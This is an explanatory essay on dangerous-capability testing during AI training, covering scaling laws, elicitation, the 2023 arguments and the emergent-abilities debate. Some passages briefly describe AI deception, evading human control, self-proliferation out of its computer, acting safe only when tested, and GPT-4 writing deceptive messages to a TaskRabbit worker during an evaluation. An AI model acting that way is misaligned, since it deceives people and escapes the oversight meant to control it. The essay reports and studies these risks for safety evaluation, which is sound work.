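# The unexpected-capabilities problem and testing AI models for danger during training

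## How large models are trained, scaled and tested

The unexpected-capabilities problem is the claim that dangerous abilities can arise in an AI model without anyone predicting or noticing them, both during development and after release. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues named the problem in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a white paper by two dozen researchers from universities, policy institutes and AI companies. In this debate, a dangerous capability is one that could enable severe harm if misused or misapplied. The paper's examples include helping a non-expert design and make a biological weapon, carrying out cyber-attacks of unprecedented force, and evading human control.

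That paper and another from the same year concluded that developers should test for such abilities during training, not only before release. Researchers have argued ever since about whether abilities really appear without warning, but several companies and government institutes have gone ahead with the testing. To understand the debate or the testing, a reader needs to know roughly how companies build these models, and why a model's average performance can be easy to forecast when its performance on a particular task is not.

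### From raw text to a working model

A language model is a mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers feed it text cut into tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. A training algorithm compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts every parameter slightly to make that token slightly more probable. Repeating this process over trillions of tokens produces a "base model". This stage, called pre-training, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

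At this stage, the model is trained only to predict the next token, and nobody specifies which abilities it should acquire. Predicting text well sometimes takes more than grammar. For example, the token after "17 + 25 =" depends on arithmetic, and the next line of a computer program depends on what the program is for. The model acquires abilities as by-products of learning to predict, which is why they can surprise its developer.

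A base model continues text, so it may respond to a question with a list of further questions. Post-training makes it useful. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, and the training procedure rewards the better ones, as judged by human preferences or by an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right or a program runs. This kind of training has produced "reasoning systems", which write out a long chain of working before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation during use, whereas earlier ones came largely from bigger pre-training runs. This limits the usefulness of the forecasting formulas below, because they describe pre-training.

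During a training run, developers periodically save copies of the model, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a complete working model. Engineers can resume training from it after a hardware failure, and testers can question it or fine-tune it as they would the finished model. Most testing during training is done on checkpoints.

A mid-run checkpoint tends to understate what the same amount of training could yield, though. Developers usually make large adjustments to the parameters early in a run and smaller ones towards its end, on a schedule fixed in advance. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, pointed out that a model partway through a long schedule predicts text worse than one whose schedule was planned to finish at that point. A mid-run checkpoint also hasn't had the post-training that could make it more capable.

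### Computation, loss and scaling laws

Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each an addition or multiplication. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used an estimate of about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, which remains standard. Passing a token through the model takes one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, or 4 FLOP.

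Take Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built at the AI company DeepMind. It has 70 billion parameters and its training text ran to 1.4 trillion tokens, so the computation was about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12), or 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. A machine performing a thousand trillion operations a second would need more than 18 years for it. Anderljung and colleagues floated 10^26 FLOP, some 170 times as much, as a line above which regulators might assume that a model could have dangerous capabilities. They also saw the weakness of any such line: algorithms improve, so the same number of FLOP buys a more capable model each year. (Some developers have therefore timed their tests by "effective compute", which adjusts the count for better algorithms and data.)

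All this computation most directly lowers the model's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token. The loss on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 in 2 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 1 in 100 gives a loss of 4.61. An average loss of 3.00 corresponds to a typical probability (strictly, a geometric mean) of about 1 in 20 for the correct token.

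Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion and found that loss fell along a remarkably regular curve as they added parameters, data or computation. A fitted formula for such a curve is a scaling law. In its simplest form it reads

L = aC^(-b)

where L is the loss, C is the training computation, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to the results of actual runs. For computation spent in the most efficient way, Kaplan and colleagues put b at about 0.050.

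Suppose a model has a loss of 3.00 and its developer builds a successor with ten times the computation. The constant a cancels out, and with b = 0.05 the new loss is the old one multiplied by 10^(-0.05), or 0.891. The loss falls to 2.67, and the typical probability of the right token rises from about 1 in 20 to about 1 in 14. Another tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss to 2.38. Progress is steady but very expensive, since halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much computation. The expense is tolerable because the progress is predictable. A company can fit the curve on small, cheap runs and estimate the loss of a large one before paying for it.

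The simple form leaves out a floor. Taken literally, it lets loss approach zero given enough computation, and that cannot happen, because text is not fully predictable; the best reader in the world could not name every next word of a novel. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted more than 400 models with a formula that includes the floor:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is their estimate of the irreducible part. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as it sees more text. For Chinchilla they come to about 0.08 and 0.16, for a total of 1.94, so by this estimate most of the remaining loss was already beyond anyone's power to remove. The simple law would take the model in the worked example from 3.00 down to 1.50 after six tenfold increases, which is below that floor. (The two teams used different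 text and cut it into tokens differently, so the comparison is rough.)

Within a sensible range, loss is about the most predictable quantity in the field, but these curves are fits to data, and careful teams have got different ones. Given ten times the computation, Kaplan and colleagues advised making the model 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow by a factor of about 3.2. They then trained Chinchilla with the same computation as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with four times as many parameters, and Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that forecasts from Hoffmann's formula get worse the further they go beyond the computation used in the runs it was fitted to. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical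 treatment of deep learning, describes a scaling law as a local empirical model and not a universal theorem.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many developers now train models well past the point that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, because a small model trained for a very long time is cheap to use afterwards. So a model's size alone no longer shows how much computation went into it.

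### What the average hides

Loss is an average over a model's predictions on all kinds of text, including recipes, court judgments, football reports and chemistry. A particular ability, such as adding three-digit numbers, affects only a minute share of those predictions, so performance on it can change quickly while the average barely moves. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, used this to explain how smooth scaling could coexist with sudden jumps on particular tasks. They compared it to weather, where a single day is much harder to forecast than the average for a season.

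Suppose one token in a million is the answer to an addition problem, and the probability a model assigns to the right answer rises from 1 in 100 to 99 in 100 between one model and the next. The loss on those tokens falls from 4.61 to 0.01, but this lowers the average loss by less than 0.000005. The tenfold increase in computation in the earlier example lowered it by 0.33, so someone watching the loss curve could not tell that the model had learned to add.

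Real models with similar losses can differ noticeably in what they can do. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues gives a loss of about 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher, a difference of under 3 per cent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice examination covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.5 per cent, more than 7 points above Gopher. The difference varied by subject. Chinchilla scored 46.1 per cent in college physics to Gopher's 34.3, both scored 41.1 in machine learning, and Chinchilla did worse in college mathematics, with 32 to Gopher's 37. Some of this variation is surely noise, as many of the subject tests have only a hundred or so questions, but nobody could have predicted the pattern from the two loss figures.

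The argument from averages shows only that a smooth loss curve is compatible with an abrupt change in some ability. It does not show that abrupt changes happen, or that no other measurement would have predicted them. Ganguli and colleagues themselves wrote that it was not clear when or why such changes occur.

### Benchmarks, danger tests and elicitation

Developers can tell little about a model's particular abilities from its loss, so they test for them directly. They usually use benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with known answers, which also let them compare models. Two examples are MMLU and GSM8K. GSM8K consists of primary-school math word problems, about 1,300 of which are for testing.

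A test for a dangerous capability should inform a decision about whether to add safeguards, restrict access, or stop. Its designers start from an account of how harm would come about and pick tasks that represent the difficult steps, such as finding an exploitable flaw in real software or fixing a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong. A benchmark measures how a model performs under standard conditions, whereas a danger test should estimate how much help a determined person with time and skill could get from the model, for example in making a weapon. Underestimating a model is also more serious in a danger test, because the company may release something it would otherwise have held back, while a GSM8K score that is ten points too low loses it only a little publicity.

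A high benchmark score does not prove that a model is useful or dangerous in practice. A model may pass a virology exam, for example, but be of little use at a laboratory bench. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which performance on pre-release tests does not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. This is partly because some models' training data included the test questions, and partly because the test tasks are narrower than real work.

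To find out the most that a model can do, testers have to use elicitation, which means drawing out its abilities by prompting it, giving it tools such as a calculator or a search engine, or fine-tuning it. For example, suppose a library has 7 shelves of 12 books, lends out 30 and gets 15 back, and a model is asked how many books are on the shelves. An older model that has to answer immediately may well give a wrong number. When told to work step by step, the same model writes 84, then 54, then 69, which is correct. The model itself has not changed, but each intermediate result becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next token, so it no longer has to get from question to answer in one step.

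The way a model is prompted can greatly change its score. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, tested an OpenAI model on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems. It got 17.7 per cent right when asked directly and 78.7 per cent when they added "Let's think step by step". With eight examples with step-by-step solutions in the prompt instead of that phrase, it got 93.0 per cent. The exact wording also mattered. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) reports 57.5 per cent for "Let's think" and 82.0 per cent for a longer instruction found by a computer search. A tester who had only asked directly would have concluded that the model could hardly do these problems. But Kojima and colleagues also found that adding "Let's think step by step" lowered the score on a test of common-sense questions, from 68.8 to 64.6 per cent.

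Prompting techniques also go out of date. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) returned to the question in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, testing three newer models of modest size on GSM8K. The step-by-step phrase still raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, from 67.3 to 81.4 per cent, but it raised that of Mathstral, a model trained for mathematical reasoning, only from 83.8 to 86.1. With worked examples written by people, the best method in 2022, Mathstral scored at most 74.2 per cent, well below its score with no help. The study is small, but it shows that the prompt that worked best for one model may lower a newer model's score, which makes new models harder to test.

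## The 2023 argument, premise by premise

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) appeared in May, the earlier of two papers that year that made the case for testing during training. Its 21 authors included staff of the AI companies Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, along with researchers from universities and policy institutes. They argued that developers need to find out what harm a model can do and whether it has any tendency to do it. They used "extreme" to mean tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or a comparable shock to the social and political order.

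"Model evaluation for extreme risks" lists nine dangerous capabilities, among them cyber-attack, deception, help with acquiring weapons, and "self-proliferation", in which a model breaks out of the computer it runs on, earns money and uses it to run other AI systems. As a rule of thumb, the paper proposes that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it acts against its developer's intentions. Under this rule, a developer cannot dismiss a worrying test result by arguing that its customers won't misuse the model.

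The white paper by Anderljung and colleagues followed in July, and seven people co-wrote both papers. It is mainly about regulation, and it describes two problems besides unexpected capabilities. Developers struggle to stop a released model from doing harm, and models spread quickly through open release, copying or theft. The three problems make one another worse. A developer cannot build safeguards against an ability it doesn't know about, and it may not discover that a model is too dangerous to spread until someone has already published, reproduced or stolen it.

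Neither paper contains a new experiment. The authors reasoned from other people's findings, and some authors worked for the companies whose conduct was at issue. In a summary of the white paper, Anderljung and colleagues called suspicion of industry bias "healthy". The white paper also includes a notice that its listed authors don't necessarily endorse every claim in it.

### The argument in four steps

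The authors didn't number their premises, but their reasoning comes to this:

1. A model can gain a specific ability that smaller models gave no means of predicting.
2. The ability can be present without anyone noticing it.
3. It can do serious harm before the developer releases the model to the public, or the release can be impossible to undo.
4. Tests at intervals can reveal the ability early enough for the developer to act.

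If all four hold, developers should test for dangerous capabilities during training as well as before and after release.

For the claim about prediction, Anderljung and colleagues pointed to sudden improvements in several language models, on tasks as varied as unscrambling words, answering questions in Farsi, and modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Markus Anderljung gave an intuition for such jumps in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Markus Anderljung regulating cutting edge AI*. A model learning to add four-digit numbers starts by guessing. It may work out that the answer should have four or five digits, and fill them in more or less at random. Its score stays poor until it picks up the actual method, and then most of its answers come out right. (Critics had already put such jumps down to the way researchers score the tests; the white paper's reply,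 in brief, is that all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter.)

None of those tasks is dangerous, though, and the authors wrote that no model of the time appeared to have the kind of abilities they feared. The main support for extrapolating from word puzzles to weapons was that nobody had a rigorous way to determine in advance whether a planned model would be dangerous, so nobody could rule it out.

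It is easier to show that an ability can go unnoticed. When Anderljung and colleagues restated the argument in January 2024, their first example was step-by-step prompting. Researchers had wide access to OpenAI's GPT-3 for nine months before anyone discovered how much this kind of prompting helped. The underlying difficulty is that a general-purpose model might be good at far more tasks than anyone could test.

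The main risk before release, according to the white paper, is theft, which can happen as soon as there is a model worth stealing. Staff and paid testers also use a model before the public does, and a company might never release it, keeping it instead to develop other products. Shevlane and colleagues added that a coding assistant used only by a company's own engineers might first need testing, for example for the ability to insert subtle security flaws into their code.

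The white paper's clearest example of a release that nobody can undo is LLaMA, a language model that Meta offered to approved researchers in February 2023. Within a week, people had posted its weights on several websites, against Meta's terms. Anderljung told 80,000 Hours that he worried a company would add safeguards to a model and let it spread, and that someone would then discover a dangerous ability in it when it was too late to recall the copies.

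Theft and irreversible release support different conclusions, which the papers do not always distinguish. The irreversibility of release is a reason to test before release, but one thorough examination of the finished model would be enough. Only the possibility of earlier harm, such as theft, is a reason to test during training. Anderljung and colleagues made this argument in a footnote, writing that because a training run can take months, it "may be sensible" to require assessments of checkpoints too, in case a dangerous ability that emerges during the run spreads, or grows as training continues.

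Shevlane and colleagues had another reason for testing early, besides theft. Tests at the end of a long development process may reveal little about the base model, especially if the developer has fine-tuned it for safety. A model that has learned to refuse requests about explosives may appear unable to answer them. Tests of an earlier checkpoint, before that training, would show more accurately what the model can do.

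In 2023, the premise with the least evidence was that tests would give enough warning. The evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release, and OpenAI and outside testers had tried GPT-4 on cyber-security work and on buying certain chemicals. These tests looked for dangerous abilities, but Shevlane and colleagues could not cite a case in which repeated tests during a training run had caught one as it developed. They proposed that tests cover a wide range of difficulty, ideally with a numerical score, so that developers could follow a model's progress towards a danger threshold, the level of ability they would consider unacceptable without safeguards. Cyber-security tests might range from spotting a known flaw in a short program to breaking into a defended network. Such a series gives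 warning only if models master the easier tasks first.

### Nobody forecast it, or nobody noticed it

The phrase "unexpected capabilities" covers both failing to forecast an ability and failing to detect it in testing, which can occur separately. For example, a developer might discover in the first week of testing that a new model can translate a language its predecessors could not. Nobody forecast the ability, but the developer now knows about it and can decide what to do. Another developer might correctly expect its next model to be good at finding software flaws, but run a badly designed test, get a low score and conclude that the forecast was wrong. It would then release a model whose abilities it has misjudged.

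The January 2024 restatement sometimes conflates failing to predict a capability with failing to notice one. It renames the problem the "Unpredictable Capabilities Problem", yet its leading example, step-by-step prompting, is at least as much a failure to notice. GPT-3 did not change during those nine months. People were asking it questions in a way that hid what it could do, and even a perfect forecast of its score on questions asked that way would not have revealed the capability.

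Developers can address failures of forecasting by improving their forecasts or by taking precautions that don't depend on them, such as testing the new model often and not making it vastly bigger than the last. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that standards might cap the jump between generations at some multiple of the computation used for the largest model known to be safe. Failures to notice an ability the model already has call for better elicitation, more varied testers and monitoring of what users discover. Testing more often doesn't fix these failures, because a test that cannot bring out an ability will miss it at every checkpoint.

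Some abilities fit neither description because they do not exist when the model is tested. Users may fine-tune a released model on specialised data, or connect it to a search engine, a calculator or other software. Anderljung and colleagues compared this to a carpenter, whose abilities depend on her tools. If somebody invents a tool a year after a model's release, tests done before release could not have measured what the model can do with it. The white paper therefore proposed repeating a lighter version of the risk assessment regularly after release, perhaps every three months, and before any large update.

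The white paper credits gradual release to users as a key way developers have learned the limits of their models. It cites a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that some of a model's abilities come to light only once a million people have it. If that is right, a few dozen people testing a checkpoint in private will miss things simply because there are so few of them. The paper also calls for outside experts to examine models before release, which would help, but they would still be far fewer than a million.

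### From small models to a pause

*An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023), a post announcing the May paper, divided the process into four phases: before training, during training, before release and after release. In the post's diagram, the developer does the testing itself during training, and outside researchers and auditors join in the phase before release.

Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to start by testing existing models, both those left over from previous training runs and the smaller experimental ones built on the way to the new model. Developers would test these for dangerous capabilities and look for anything that gets worse as models get bigger, then use the results to try to forecast how the planned model will perform.

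In an invented example, a company has trained three models, using 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and is planning a fourth with 10^26. The three scored 2, 4 and 8 per cent on a test of breaking into computer systems. The score has doubled with each tenfold increase in computation, so the forecast for the fourth model is 16 per cent.

The forecast feeds into a risk assessment for the planned run. If the company has set its danger threshold at 50 per cent, a forecast of 16 per cent is well below it and training can begin. If the forecast is more worrying, the company might delay the run until it has better security, or plan to test more checkpoints during training. Anderljung and colleagues suggested both measures.

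Then come the tests during the run. Shevlane and colleagues wrote only that researchers "could" run them at regular intervals, and neither paper fixed how long an interval should be. (Google DeepMind's framework of 2024 had models tested again after every six-fold rise in training computation or three months of fine-tuning, as Semafor reported.)

If a result is alarming, the company can study why the ability emerged. It can also change the training data, the model's architecture, the tasks the model practises on, or the techniques meant to make it behave as intended. Shevlane and colleagues insisted that such changes should address the underlying cause, since a developer could easily improve a bad score without making the model any safer. If the company isn't confident that it can train a safe model of the planned size, it can train a smaller or weaker one.

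It can also delay a run that has not started, or pause one that has. In a survey of 51 experts cited by Anderljung and colleagues, 93 per cent thought that companies should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. In a footnote, Shevlane and colleagues advised that a company that might have to pause should have other useful work ready for its computers, and should avoid firm promises to customers or investors about when a particular model will come out. A company with an announced launch date and no other work for its chips will find it much harder to act on a bad result.

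### When an ability appears only at scale

In the invented example, suppose the finished new model scores 70 per cent instead of 16. The three earlier scores were accurate and the extrapolation was reasonable, but somewhere above 10^25 FLOP the model learned a method that its predecessors lacked. The argument is a warning about this kind of event, and studying smaller models gave no sign of it.

Shevlane and colleagues conceded this point under the heading "Emergence", writing that some abilities appear only at greater scale, which makes forecasting from small models much harder. They also mentioned U-shaped scaling, where performance falls as models grow and then rises again. Anyone extrapolating from the falling part of that curve would predict further decline and miss the later improvement.

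The more often abilities jump without warning, the stronger the reason for testing and the less a developer can learn from small models. If all abilities improved smoothly, small models would be excellent guides to larger ones, but there would be fewer surprises to guard against. Studying small models is most useful when some dangerous abilities grow steadily and others don't. Even then, a developer looking at three low scores cannot tell which kind of ability it is dealing with.

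The white paper contains a similar tension. Anderljung and colleagues based much of their case on the unpredictability of specific abilities, but also hoped that researchers might discover scaling laws for dangerous ones. These positions are compatible if the abilities were unpredictable only with the methods of 2023. In that case, the claim about prediction could weaken as forecasting improves, but the danger of missing an ability that a model already has would remain.

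Part of the objection doesn't apply to tests on the model in training, because they don't require extrapolating from one model to another. From the first day of the run, a checkpoint has the same design, training data and number of parameters as the finished model. A small model may never acquire an ability that depends on size, however long it trains, but the checkpoint is already big enough. In the example, the new run uses ten times the computation of the largest previous model, so every checkpoint after the first tenth of the run has also had more training computation than any model the company has tested before.

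Suppose the model scores 12 per cent a quarter of the way through training and 35 per cent at the halfway point. It has already scored more than twice what the company forecast for the finished model. Even without knowing why, the company can see that its forecast was wrong and that the model is probably close to the 50 per cent threshold.

But if the score had still been 12 per cent at the halfway point and had jumped in the second half, the company would have discovered the jump only at the next test. By then the model would have been over the danger threshold, and thieves or careless staff could already have had access to it. If the tests can bring out an ability, regular testing limits how long it can go undetected to roughly one interval plus the time the tests take. Testing gives advance warning only if something measurable improves before the dangerous ability arrives. Tests on checkpoints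 also tend to understate what the finished model can do.

In the white paper, Anderljung and colleagues suggested more frequent checkpoints as a precaution a developer might take after predicting a new model's abilities, partly from small-scale experiments. A company that followed this advice would test least often when its forecast was reassuring. In the example, the forecast was reassuring but wrong. If abilities can appear without warning, the minimum frequency of testing should not depend on the forecast.

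### What tests can miss, and the harm they can do

Shevlane and colleagues called testing necessary but not sufficient. Testers can look only for the routes to harm that they have thought of, and a highly capable model might find others. Some of the danger also depends on things outside the model, such as tools that other companies have yet to release. And a model that could tell when it was being tested might behave well only during the test, so Shevlane and colleagues wanted researchers to study its internal workings as well as its answers.

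They also worried that people would trust the results too much. Completing a dangerous task in a test shows that a model can do it, but failing doesn't show that it can't, because the testers may have chosen the wrong prompt. A long run of reassuring results from successive checkpoints is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks, particularly if every test used the same methods, and a company under pressure to release the model may overlook this.

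The methods were crude. According to Anderljung and colleagues, in most danger tests of the time, experts chose an undesirable behaviour and improvised ways to provoke it. They wanted tests that were more standardised, less dependent on the tester's judgement, cheaper, and better indicators of real danger. The first two qualities matter a great deal for testing at intervals. If one expert tests the March checkpoint and a more ingenious one tests April's, a higher score in April may reflect the change of expert.

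Tests can themselves do harm. Hostile governments may learn from a published result that a new kind of weapon is feasible. Test questions about weapons can serve as training data for another model, and a technique that testers use to bring out a hidden ability will also work for criminals. Shevlane and colleagues compared some of this research to "gain-of-function" work in virology, where scientists deliberately make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The tests may also affect people outside the laboratory. While assessing GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. In the extreme case, a model being tested for the ability to spread by itself could do so if the test were badly managed.

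Acting on test results creates another hazard. A developer might train a model, deliberately or by accident, on the tests meant to assess it, which the paper compares to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. Keeping some tests private helps with this, but it helps less with a slower effect the paper also describes. If developers keep abandoning or altering the training runs that produce bad results, over the years they will favour methods that produce good ones, and some of those methods may yield models that only appear safe. Any test that guides such decisions adds to this pressure, even if it is private.

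### Acting before the evidence is in

The white paper thanks Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching group fast.ai, for feedback. In the same month, he published a critique of this kind of proposal, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. Howard (2023) argued that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably be ineffective or make matters worse by concentrating power. He called for humility, wide consultation and responses that could evolve as people learned more about the technology. A later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, expresses a milder version of the same doubt. It rejects the idea of a sudden "fast takeoff" in AI and predicts that more distant developments will be easier to prepare for once the nearer ones have happened.

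A serious objection to the 2023 argument is that if specific abilities are so hard to predict, it is unclear why anyone should trust a prediction that some of them will be catastrophic. Accepting the argument means acting on a danger that nobody has observed, based on forecasts that are unreliable by its own premises.

Anderljung and colleagues accepted much of this. They wrote that the next generation of models might prove less risky than they feared, and that they did not yet know which early measures would be most useful for the cost. In the white paper they acknowledged that identifying risks in advance is "far from straightforward" and that regulating prematurely could lock in bad rules. They answered that the risks could also prove greater than expected, and that preparation takes time, so modest steps should begin before the evidence is complete. In 2024, Anderljung and colleagues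 added that if AI proved less dangerous than expected, governments might need to reduce the burden on developers.

This answer depends heavily on the claim that some harm cannot be undone. If the first signs of trouble are small and reversible, people can wait for them and learn a lot with little harm. But if the first sign could be a stolen or published model that helps someone make a weapon, people who wait for it may learn of the danger too late to prevent the harm. Howard's objection also has more force against restrictions than against tests, because tests are one way to learn more about the technology, and anyone who wants policy to follow the evidence has some reason to want them. Toby Shevlane made the related point in Fortune's *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety* (2023) that any standard for deciding whether a system is safe to release requires tools for finding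 out what the system can do.

A pause is harder to defend on those grounds. The white paper put the computing cost of a 10^26 FLOP run at around $100 million or more, and a company that stopped one halfway because of a test score would risk losing much of that money. Shevlane and colleagues wrote that "sufficiently concerning" results should lead to a delay or a pause, but did not specify how concerning a result would have to be.

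## Emergent abilities and the claim that they are an artefact of measurement

The first premise of the 2023 argument was that a model can gain an ability that could not have been predicted from smaller models. The evidence for this came largely from 2022, when Wei, Tay and colleagues at Google, DeepMind and two American universities published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They collected dozens of cases in which language models failed at a task until they reached a certain size and then succeeded. They called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and traced the idea to the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different".

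Taken literally, the definition covers every ability of every model, because each is absent from some smaller model, such as one with two parameters, which can do nothing useful. Wei accepted this point in a later blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, but thought it a quibble. In practice, he and his colleagues looked for scores that stay close to that of random guessing over a wide range of training computation and then climb well above it.

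### Four senses of "emergent"

People have used "emergent" for at least four different properties, and much of the later argument comes from mixing them up. An ability may be sharp, meaning it goes from almost absent to almost complete over a narrow range of model sizes. It may be unpredicted, meaning nobody could forecast it from smaller models. It may be untrained, meaning the developer never set it as a goal. Or it may be unnoticed, meaning the model has it but nobody has yet got the model to show it.

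An ability can have one of these properties without the others. Almost everything a base model can do is untrained in this sense, yet many such abilities improve steadily as models get larger. Ganguli and colleagues give an example of an unnoticed ability from AI Dungeon, a video game whose makers fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing. Players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic. GPT-3 had been able to do this all along, so the ability was unnoticed but had not appeared in a sudden jump.

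A change can be sharp without being unpredicted, or the reverse, though the two properties are easy to confuse. For example, water freezes abruptly at a well-known temperature, while a language can change slowly over a century in ways that no linguist foresaw.

The 2022 definition covers any ability that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Wei and colleagues then inferred that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. In his blog post, Wei also noted that trainers don't specify these abilities, and that nobody knows their full range because nobody has tested every task. Both observations would hold even if every sharp curve were an artefact of measurement. The first premise requires only that abilities be unpredicted, whether they appear gradually or suddenly.

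### The scores of 2022

The best-known example is three-digit addition. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, and Ganguli and colleagues report that every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 per cent of the sums right. The version with 13 billion got 8 per cent right, and the one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25 per cent. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30 per cent, and the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60 per cent. All these models date from 2020 to 2022, and their scores are now useful mainly as evidence of what anyone could have foreseen at the time.

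The most telling case is Word in Context, a test of whether a model understands how a word's meaning depends on the sentence around it. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suspected a flaw in the design and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Chinchilla, trained with somewhat more computation, also did no better than chance. Google then built PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and about eight times the computation of GPT-3. PaLM clearly beat chance without reading text in both directions, so the design had not been the obstacle that GPT-3's developers suspected. Wei and colleagues cite this case as a warning against assuming that a certain kind of model cannot do a task.

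To see how common such cases were, two of the authors sorted by eye the curves for 210 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection that hundreds of researchers had contributed to. They classed 58 tasks as improving smoothly and 67 as emergent. No model beat chance on another 45, and the remaining 40 fitted none of these descriptions, some because the results were too noisy. The kind of task was little help in predicting where performance would jump. The most famous example was an arithmetic one, but a fairly low share of arithmetic tasks were emergent.

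The curves have very few points in the range where abilities seem to emerge. GPT-3 had no version between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and the larger of those two models used about 14 times as much computation as the smaller. Gopher's next-largest version had 7.1 billion parameters, and the full model used more than 40 times as much computation. For Chinchilla, the corresponding gap was about 66 times. With gaps this wide, gradual improvement can look like a sudden jump.

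Wei agreed that the curves would probably look continuous if enough intermediate model sizes were tested. He didn't think this helped forecasters, because the small models all score about the same and their scores don't show at what size performance will start to rise. He contrasted GPT-4's loss, which OpenAI could predict on some tests from models using less than a thousandth of the computation, with abilities that nobody could predict even from a model using half the computation.

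A threshold found in one family of models does not carry over to another. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while the largest GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA, an earlier Google model, did not, though both were more than twice its size and were trained with more computation. They suggest that better training data or differences in design may explain this, but they did not test either explanation. A regulator who relied on GPT-3's results to predict the size at which PaLM would learn these tasks would therefore have been wrong.

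### Why steady improvement can look like a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued instead that models often improve steadily, and that the researcher's way of scoring them produces the jump. By "emergent" they meant both sharp and unpredictable. The three Stanford computer scientists posted the paper on 28 April 2023, a few weeks before the first of the two papers on testing during training, and it later received an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, one of the main conferences in machine learning.

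Their mathematical illustration starts from a scaling law. Suppose that the loss on each token of an answer falls as the number of parameters N rises:

L = (c/N)^a

Here c and a are positive constants. By the definition of loss, the probability that the model gives to the right token is then

p = e^(-L)

and it climbs gradually towards 1 as the model grows. Now suppose that the answer is n tokens long and that the examiner gives a point only if every token is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of a point is

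exact match ≈ p^n

For an answer of ten tokens the results are as follows.

| Chance that each token is right | Exact match | Wrong tokens, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5.0 |
| 0.65 | 1.3% | 3.5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1.0 |
| 0.97 | 74% | 0.3 |

The figures in the right-hand column fall at a fairly even pace. In the middle column, the first two figures would look like zero on an ordinary graph and the next three would look like a sudden rise, even though the model's underlying skill is the same in both columns.

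GPT-3's addition scores can serve as a rough illustration. If a three-digit sum has three digits in its answer and each digit is one token, an exact-match score of 1 per cent corresponds to a chance of about 22 per cent on each digit. A score of 8 per cent corresponds to 43, and a score of 80 to 93. On this reading the 13-billion-parameter model, which appeared to be hopeless at addition, was getting more than two digits in five right. (The real sums sometimes run to four digits, and GPT-3's tokens don't match digits so neatly.)

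Small tests make the illusion worse. In the top row of the table, the model gives a perfect answer about once in 1,000 attempts. On a 100-question test, it has about a 90 per cent chance (0.999^100) of getting none right, so the tester will probably record zero and conclude that the ability is absent. The tester would need around 3,000 questions to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one success.

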